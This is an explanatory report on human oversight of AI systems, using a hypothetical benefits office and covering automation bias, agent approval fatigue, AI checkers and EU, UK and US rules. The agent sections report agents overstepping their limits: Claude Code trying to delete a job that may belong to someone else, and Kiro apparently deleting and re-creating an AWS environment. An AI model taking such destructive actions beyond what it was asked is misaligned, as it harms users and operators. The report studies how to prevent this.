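Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so this does not show that feeling accountable caused the difference. Professionals who already take responsibility for their work may have little to gain from another demand to justify it.

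Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's use of automation, and notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins also cites a broader review of accountability, which found that it helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but did not know to whom. At work, a reviewer usually knows her manager and may know that he dislikes overrides, in which case she could satisfy him by agreeing with the tool.

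The benefits office could tell reviewers in advance that an appeals officer will ask them to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including approvals. If each reviewer discussed four cases a month for 15 minutes per case, the discussions would take less than 1% of the team's time.

### What supports the EDPS checklist

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions, but other organisations can use it to examine their own arrangements. It is a self-assessment tool and does not establish legal compliance. Some of its recommendations have much more evidence behind them than others.

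| Recommendation | Main support | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train staff about automation bias and known failures | Experiments, including Skitka's | No reduction in omissions in that experiment |
| Give reviewers no other tasks while they review | Experiments in which competing tasks weakened monitoring | The job may become monotonous |
| Test staff without the system | Studies of doctors give some reason for concern about lost skill | Unaided decisions take longer |
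| Have more than one person check high-stakes decisions independently | Calculation; the experiment with pairs found no benefit | At least twice the review time |
| Show confidence scores and plain-language reasons | Mixed experimental results | Can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Plant anomalies | Airport security | May increase false overrides |
| Let staff stop the whole system without reprisal | Manufacturing | A backlog while the system is off |
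| Look for root causes after a failure | Aviation and other safety-critical work | Takes experienced staff away from cases |
| Audit samples of decisions, both positive and negative | Auditing practice | Finds errors only after they take effect |
| Set workload limits, rotate staff and schedule cool-down periods | Reasoning about fatigue, time pressure and habit | More staff or longer queues |

An office that adopted every item at once could spend much of its review time on the controls. The checklist gives 10% as an example of how many decision logs to sample, which for the benefits office means 1,000 cases a month. If each took 15 minutes to examine fully, auditing would take the equivalent of 10% of the team's time, leaving reviewers less time to catch errors before the letters went out.

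The office can try a control on half of its reviewers before adopting it for everyone. Suppose ten randomly chosen reviewers enter the income before they see the tool's figure, while the other ten work as usual. Each group receives 100 seeded errors, and the first catches 75% while the second catches 62%. This 13-point gap is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the office would need a longer trial to detect a smaller improvement. It should also compare the two groups' false override rates.

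## What changes when the AI system acts instead of advising?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions in other systems, such as updating a database, emailing an employer or starting a payment. The checks described so far are for systems that make a recommendation and wait for a person to act on it. An agent can change several records before anyone looks at its work. If staff must approve every action, they may receive more requests than they can read.

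### From one output to twenty steps

Suppose the benefits office replaces its tool with an agent that takes each application from arrival to decision in 20 steps. It fetches the payslips and rent records, calculates the applicant's income, updates her file and drafts a letter. In the last step, it issues the decision by sending the letter and either starting a payment or closing the case.

With the old tool, a wrong income figure stayed on the screen until a reviewer dealt with it. The agent writes the wrong figure, €2,400, to the applicant's file at step 8, uses it to recalculate her housing supplement at step 12, and at step 15 marks her as ineligible in a register that other departments use. A reviewer who notices the mistake at step 20 can stop the refusal letter, but must also find and undo the earlier changes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from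 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a similar supply-chain example, in which one invented stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If a case takes 20 steps, each step is right 99% of the time independently of the others, and any wrong step spoils the case, only about 82% of cases come out right (0.99²⁰). The office would have about 1,800 wrong cases a month instead of 500. To match the old tool's 5% error rate, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may correct its own mistake later, but an office that tests each step separately could still be badly misled by a 99% score.

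An agent can also exceed its instructions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who asked its coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. At the benefits office, an agent told to close duplicate applications might close those of a father and son with the same name.

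### The approval calculation

A cautious manager might require approval for every step. With 10,000 cases a month and 20 steps in each, the agent would make 200,000 requests a month, or 500 per reviewer per day. A reviewer with 375 minutes a day would have 45 seconds for each request.

The office still allows 15 minutes per case but now divides it equally among the steps, so a reviewer has 45 seconds to approve a refusal, the same as for opening a file. That isn't enough time to compare a payslip with the income rules. Errors also make up a smaller share of what she reviews. If 500 cases a month each contain one wrong step, only one request in 400 is wrong, compared with one recommendation in 20 before.

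If the agent asks for approval only before issuing the decision, the one step the office cannot undo, each reviewer again has 25 requests a day and 15 minutes for each.

| When the agent asks for approval | Requests per reviewer per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Before all 20 steps | 500 | 45 seconds |
| Before three irreversible steps | 75 | 5 minutes |
| Before one irreversible step | 25 | 15 minutes |

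This works only if the other 19 steps are reversible. Suppose the agent emails the applicant's employer to confirm her wages. The email reveals that she has applied for benefits, and nobody can take that back. Two such steps in addition to the final decision would cut the time per request to five minutes, so it might be better for the office to remove them, for example by asking the applicant herself for proof of her wages.

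The reviewer also needs to see the payslip entries and every change the agent has made. Otherwise, she will spend her 15 minutes on the agent's summary. Even with this access, the office only returns to its earlier position, in which reviewers miss 190 of 500 errors.

### How people respond to constant requests

People who receive many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them closely. This is called approval fatigue, and some of the most detailed published figures on it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Users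 were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

Users' settings are more direct evidence of weak oversight than the 97% approval rate. People may have read the requests and approved them because most of the commands were probably safe, but they cannot review requests they have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

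Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A benefits reviewer with 45 seconds per request would get through 50 in less than 40 minutes.

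The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A caseworker who knows that a family could lose its rent money might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over to other work, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

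### When output outgrows review

Reviewers can also fall behind because AI helps everyone else produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

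Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The company's pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review as before. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. An AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

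The reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. If these figures share a starting point, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI-written changes were no less likely to receive a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. This suggests that the reviewers ran out of time rather than placing special trust in AI.

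The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the reversal rate would not reveal hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other organisations may see smaller gains in output.

Public software projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. The review rate among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below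 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

If the benefits office took on 3.1 times as many applications with 1.5 times as many reviewers, reviewers would have just over seven minutes for each application. The office can't undo the harm to a family that had no money for rent for a month, whereas a software company can often restore the previous version of its code.

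### A disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for about 13 hours in a region of mainland China. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, the service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

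TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. In its account, the engineers let Kiro resolve a problem without intervening, and the agent decided to "delete and re-create the environment". One source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". A copy of the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

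Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder reports that Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

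The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later said in a public statement that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes that statement.

Amazon never published its internal report, so outsiders can't determine which account is right. As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could surely have deleted the environment, but they might not have chosen to, or might have asked a colleague first. If the newspaper's account is right, narrower permissions or a second approval could have prevented the outage whatever the agent decided. The organisation using the agent controlled both safeguards, so a deployer can learn from the case without knowing who was at fault.

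### Limiting what an agent can do

The benefits office can limit the damage from its agent's bad choices, even though it can't control every choice the agent makes. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and enforcing this through access controls instead of instructions. An agent with access to the fraud database might open it even if told not to. The office could let its agent read the payslips and rent records for the current application and draft a decision, but block it from issuing the decision until a reviewer approves it.

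Limits on value and volume reduce the damage from errors nobody anticipated. Suppose the office grants 350 applications a day with an average first payment of €600, or €210,000, and stops the agent once payments reach €230,000 in a day. An error that overpays everyone by €500 would reach the limit before the end of the day, but one that overpays everyone by €50 would add only €17,500 and stay below it. A spending limit also can't detect wrongful refusals, because they cost the office nothing. The office therefore needs a separate limit on refusals. If it normally refuses about 150 applications a day, it could pause the agent at 180.

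The office can make some actions easier to undo. The agent could keep the old value whenever it changes a record and mark an application as closed instead of deleting it. The office could hold approved letters until the next morning, which gives staff time to withdraw them but makes each applicant wait a day longer.

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a system outside its normal work. It also recommends blocking an action when the approval process fails. If no reviewer is available, the office's letters should wait, even if that creates a backlog.

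Someone must also be able to stop the agent while it is working. The stop procedure should cut off the agent's access, because a message telling it to stop may not be enough, and should list the unfinished cases. At 500 cases a day, the agent would handle about 40 in the half hour it might take to reach the person with authority to stop it. The office should test the procedure on a working day and count how many actions still go through after the order to stop.

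Each agent needs its own identity. If an agent uses a reviewer's login, the records will show her making changes she never saw, and the office can't block the agent without locking her out too. IMDA recommends linking the identity to a supervising agent, person or department, and recording who delegated authority. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the dispute over Kiro suggests that even this may be too much.

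The action log should show what the agent did and who authorised it to act. An entry might read: "Agent 3, authorised by J. Novak on 2 March to update income records until 30 June, changed monthly income from €1,900 to €2,400 at 10:42; no approval required." If the change was wrong, the office can ask Novak why the agent was allowed to make it without approval, and is less likely to blame the reviewer who saw the case last.

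### Singapore's guidance on accountability and automation bias

IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies on the first version of its framework, then published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework covers limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. It acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

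IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior decision-makers set the permitted uses and limits, product teams test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. Organisations should also use contracts to clarify each outside supplier's obligations, and reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. This division is useful for planning, but it does not ensure that reviewers have enough time, since a reviewer who follows every rule can still have only 45 seconds per request.

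IMDA regards automation bias as a growing concern because people tend to trust a system more after it has performed reliably. It recommends training people to recognise an agent's typical failures and regularly auditing their approvals. Auditors might look for low override rates, short response times and people whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

Override rates and review times are as hard to interpret for an agent as they were for the tool. For example, the person whose decisions stand out might be the only one who opens the payslips. The office could use these measures to choose which approvals to examine, as well as running its seeded-error tests.

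The framework includes companies' accounts of their own practice. Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

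Tencent's coding agent can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent within a project, though the system may require new approval if a later command looks suspicious. Lasting approvals reduce the number of requests, but they let a person authorise actions she has not yet seen. These accounts don't include error rates, so they are more useful as examples of design than as evidence that the designs work.

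### AI systems that review other AI systems

If staff can't read everything an agent does, an organisation can have a second AI system check the agent's actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check examines riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then usually looks for a safer alternative, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

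In Anthropic's experiment, an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The AI reviewer did not get worse as sessions grew longer, so it can read far more than people can.

The check did less well on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of routine actions by mistake. At that rate, the benefits office's 200,000 steps a month would produce about 800 false alarms, or two per reviewer per day, which seems manageable.

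A second AI system adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Both may have learned from similar data, or may read the same outdated rent record. Anthropic's check and the agent it checked both ran on the company's Claude models. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that they cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action. This removes one source of shared error, but Anthropic did not test whether another company's model would have caught what its own missed. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, every system missed the same seven planted errors.

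People may also struggle to catch the dangerous commands that an automated check misses. Anthropic's testers refused only six of the 116 that the check let through, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers caught few dangerous commands overall, so more careful reviewers might add more.

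Suppose the benefits office adds an AI checker that catches 60% of the agent's 500 errors, and staff correct everything it catches. Reviewers who catch 62% of the remaining 200 errors would miss 76. But if half of the 500 errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it catches none of those and 60% of the rest, which is 150. Reviewers then miss 133 of the other 350. If the checker's approval also makes reviewers less careful, and their catch rate falls to 45%, they miss about 193, slightly more than the 190 they would miss with no checker.

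The office can reduce this risk by giving the checker different evidence. A simple rule that compares the agent's income figure with the applicant's tax record may catch an error that a second language model would repeat after reading the same payslip. The office can also test an AI checker overnight on hundreds of deliberately planted errors, without taking up reviewers' time, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the checker changes.

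Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also acknowledges in its engineering post that someone who already checks every action carefully may be less protected if they switch to the automated check. At the benefits office, the AI checker could examine the 19 reversible steps while reviewers concentrate on the final decision.

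## What do laws and standards require of the deploying organisation?

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to appoint people able to oversee it. For the benefits office, most of these duties begin in December 2027. Data protection law already applies, and regulators can disregard a token human check. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an office whose trained reviewers miss 190 errors a month may find it hard to tell whether it complies.

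### How the AI Act divides the work

Article 14 applies to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the amended text, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the product must enable the people who oversee it to:

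1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. stop it in a safe state.

The benefits tool's provider would probably have to disclose that it never tested the tool on self-employed applicants, and show reviewers which payments make up an income total. The Act does not require a second reviewer for benefits decisions, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

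In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define support, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. But a reviewer who has 3.75 minutes for a 15-minute check does not seem to have the support she needs.

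The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A public authority must register its use of the system, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

If the office has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises AI products). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory refusals could count as one.

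A deployer also becomes a provider under Article 25, even without intending to, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. If the office started using a general-purpose chatbot to assess eligibility, it could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

### What applies now and what comes later

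Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025, but the amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee any individual's level. Showing reviewers a slide presentation might satisfy this requirement, although the experiments on training suggest that practice with the tool's real mistakes would help them more.

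| Duty | Starts | What it would have the benefits office do |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Already applies | Teach reviewers how the tool fails and whom its errors harm |
| Build for oversight (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 | Obtain the tool's known limits, its income breakdown and a stop function from the provider |
| Assign overseers, monitor, suspend and report (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | Give reviewers time and authority, and name who can stop the tool |
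| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 2 December 2027 | Complete the assessment before first use and notify the authority |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, because its tool is not part of such a product |

The extra time for public authorities that already use a system, until August 2030, covers the duties that start in 2027.

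The amendments also let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people. Deployers may do this only if other data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The office could use this permission to find out whether its wrong refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group, which no reviewer could see from her own files.

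### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these organisations must describe the process in which they will use it, how long and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to those people. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

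The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to develop. It must update the assessment when circumstances change, so an office that cut its team from 20 reviewers to five would have to revise its description of oversight. Where the deployer's data protection impact assessment, a similar requirement under the GDPR, already covers a point, the deployer can refer to it.

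The office could complete this description without having measured what its reviewers miss. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. If that is right, a national authority could ask the office for the results of a seeded-error test.

### When human intervention is meaningful

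European guidelines on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions say that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), tries to explain what this means in practice. Its chapters on people, technology and design, process, and governance cover matters such as workload, authority, the order in which a screen presents information, and testing.

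According to the draft, the person assessing a case must consider all the relevant information, including facts that the algorithm does not use. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and an assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. An organisation that does not allow for such judgements may be making solely automated decisions, even though a person approves each one.

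At the benefits office, a reviewer would need to be able to correct the tool's income figure, consider documents the tool ignored and phone an applicant about an odd payment. The draft also describes an intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in favour of insurance customers too often, and warns that such interests can hinder meaningful intervention. A 2% limit on overrides raises the same concern.

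The authority does not assume that more human discretion is always better, because assessors have their own biases and a request for more information can burden the person who receives it. It also warns that a long list of questions about human intervention can distract an organisation from considering whether it should use an algorithm for the decision at all.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final version kept the four-part structure and the requirement to look beyond the algorithm's inputs. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation asked whether the guidance would be binding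 or advisory. The authority described the draft as a tool, not a checklist, but it can investigate organisations, so they would be unwise to ignore its views.

The same authority distinguishes making decisions from selecting cases to check. According to a parliamentary summary of its advice (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the Dutch tax, benefits and customs services may use automated risk selection without a specific legal basis if it only helps them decide whether to take steps such as asking questions, and if any consequences come only after meaningful human intervention. The advice itself (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) also requires an organisation to investigate and address the risk of discrimination in advance, and to reassess it periodically. A benefits office that used its tool to choose which files to examine closely would have a better case than one whose reviewers signed the refusals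 the tool recommended.

Under the amended UK GDPR, anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, set out a practical test in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the amendment. Reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. For the benefits office, this test requires much the same as the Dutch one.

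### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the federal government has rules for its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A federal benefits office's tool would very likely qualify.

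The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems. Agencies must test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. For the benefits office, the main difference from the AI Act would be that the office itself had to test the tool before relying on it. The memorandum does not bind state agencies or private companies.

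State laws tend to cover particular sectors or uses. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so a health insurer may not leave a denial to an algorithm. The law would not by itself prevent the problem alleged in the nH Predict case, where UnitedHealth says physicians already made the decisions. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. That requirement would apply more clearly to a benefits chatbot than to a tool that only reviewers see.

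California's privacy regulator has also defined human involvement for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rule does not apply to a public benefits office, but its three conditions would make a sensible internal standard.

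### Voluntary standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends that organisations define who oversees a system, document and assess the oversight process, and decide who can switch the system off. The benefits office could meet much of this with its list of accountable owners and a tested stop procedure.

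ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how to manage AI across an organisation. The office would need an AI policy, assessments of risk and impact, internal audits, and a routine for correcting problems the audits find. An outside auditor can certify this management system, but the certificate would not show how many wrong refusals the office's reviewers catch.

European harmonised standards have more legal weight. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting a standard that covers human oversight, and ISO and IEC were preparing separate guidance on the subject. If a provider claims to follow either document, the deployer should ask whether it is a draft and, for the European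 one, whether it is listed. Even a listed standard would mainly help the provider show that it had designed the tool properly, and would not specify how many reviewers the deployer should employ.

### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of work does not fit the causes of automation bias. The Act requires providers to make it possible for staff to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, much of the training and what happens to people who disagree with the system. If the benefits office cut its team to five, the provider could do very little about the result.

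Providers may also treat a warning as enough to make reviewers aware of automation bias. A banner might look like compliance, but in Skitka's flight experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. A provider might instead protect itself by making the system's output sound less certain, so that people override it more often. The deployer and the affected people would bear the consequences of the extra mistakes.

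Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act together. They argue that if staff's competence, training and support must serve effective oversight, deployers should also make staff aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes. This interpretation seems reasonable, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

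A breach would be difficult to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong decision rarely shows that bias caused it. The reviewer who never opened the payslip showing the €500 back payment may have had automation bias, or may have been rushing through a long queue. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the information staff received and the time stamps on their decisions.

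Sometimes nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and a system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold the provider chose as its fairness test. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not depend on that threshold. Benefits rules give a clear answer more often, so the benefits office should find it easier to show which decisions were wrong.

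Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best approach, but they expect lawmakers to find this too costly to require for every high-risk system. For the benefits office, the cost of a seeded-error test looks modest. The test would measure over-reliance without showing whether automation bias caused it, but the office needs to fix over-reliance whatever the cause.

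Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a decision may still count as automated under the GDPR even if the organisation complies with the AI Act and the reviewer is well trained and aware of automation bias.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can do the oversight assigned to them. He argues that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and both agency and vendor can avoid blame when that person misses an error.

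The argument applies to the benefits office, which would struggle to justify buying a tool that it knew made 500 mistakes a month. Adding 20 reviewers makes the purchase sound responsible, even if nobody knows whether they catch 62% of the errors or 10%.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its planned human oversight. The public would then have a democratic opportunity to approve or reject that justification. Under this proposal, the benefits office would need to run a trial with its own reviewers before deploying the tool, because a staffing plan would not be sufficient evidence.

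This alternative has drawbacks. A trial of oversight takes time, and meanwhile applicants still depend on the existing process, which also produces errors. Public approval may suit a national welfare system but seems excessive for every minor change to its software. An agency could also design a trial around errors that are easy to catch, so someone independent would need to examine the evidence.

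### The case for the mandates

The AI Act justifies its duties on deployers on the grounds that harm can come from how an organisation uses a system as well as from its design. Recital 93, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, describes deployers as best placed to understand how they will use a system and whom it may affect, and so able to identify risks that the provider did not foresee. For example, the benefits office knows that many of its applicants do seasonal work, while the provider may have tested the tool mainly on people with steady wages.

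A legal mandate also gives people inside the organisation stronger grounds to object. A review manager who opposes cutting her team from 20 to five has a better argument if the law requires necessary support than if she can only cite good practice. Without a legal duty, an organisation under financial pressure may drop its reviewers. At the benefits office, imperfect oversight still leads to fewer wrong decisions than no oversight, though Green could fairly reply that the office should also compare both with not using the tool.

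The mandates and Green's proposal are partly compatible, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier take this to mean that effectiveness is the legal standard, which a provider could not meet just by supplying a warning and a stop button. If courts agree and apply the same reasoning to deployers, the benefits office would need to prove that it employs reviewers and provide evidence of what they catch.

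## How does an organisation assess these risks and decide whether to deploy?

An organisation can assess an AI-supported process by describing the work and the people who do it, identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often it would happen and how much harm it would do, and choosing how to treat the risks. It then judges the residual risk, which is what remains after controls are in place, and decides whether to deploy. Afterwards it monitors the results and reassesses when something changes. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies published in September, supports most of these steps with questions, scales and a workbook. But the scales leave open what to count, so the same wrong decisions by the benefits office can score 4 or 20 out of 25.

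### Describing the work

Gaube and colleagues' documentation template suits the first step. The organisation describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they follow. It then describes its oversight in the same way, including how that oversight could fail, for example because a monitoring dashboard shows old data. It also sets out what the overseers watch, how often they look, how they decide and what they can do. It completes the oversight parts separately for individual outputs, patterns across cases and compliance.

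The benefits office could quickly describe its checks on individual outputs, but for patterns across cases it might have nobody to name.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it clarified responsibilities and revealed dependencies people might have overlooked. They also report that good answers required people who knew the task and people who knew the technology. They did not test whether an organisation catches more errors after completing the template.

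People who fill in a template in a meeting room tend to describe the official procedure. While introducing Assist, a generative AI tool for British government communicators, Government Communications also interviewed users and read random samples of their anonymised prompts (*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit*, 2025). The benefits office could spend a morning watching reviewers work and might discover that one team is using the tool for self-employed applicants.

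### Listing what could go wrong

The UK Government sorts risks into nine categories: financial, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. The questions about human review come under technical robustness rather than a separate category for human oversight. They cover whether users have a role in the system's performance and whether they have the expertise, information and training for it.

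Those questions leave out whether reviewers have enough time and can disagree without being punished. Under accountability, the government asks about authority and resources, but only for the people who manage the system and its risks. An office could give good answers about its managers even if five reviewers were struggling with 500 applications a day. The simplest remedy is to add oversight as a tenth category.

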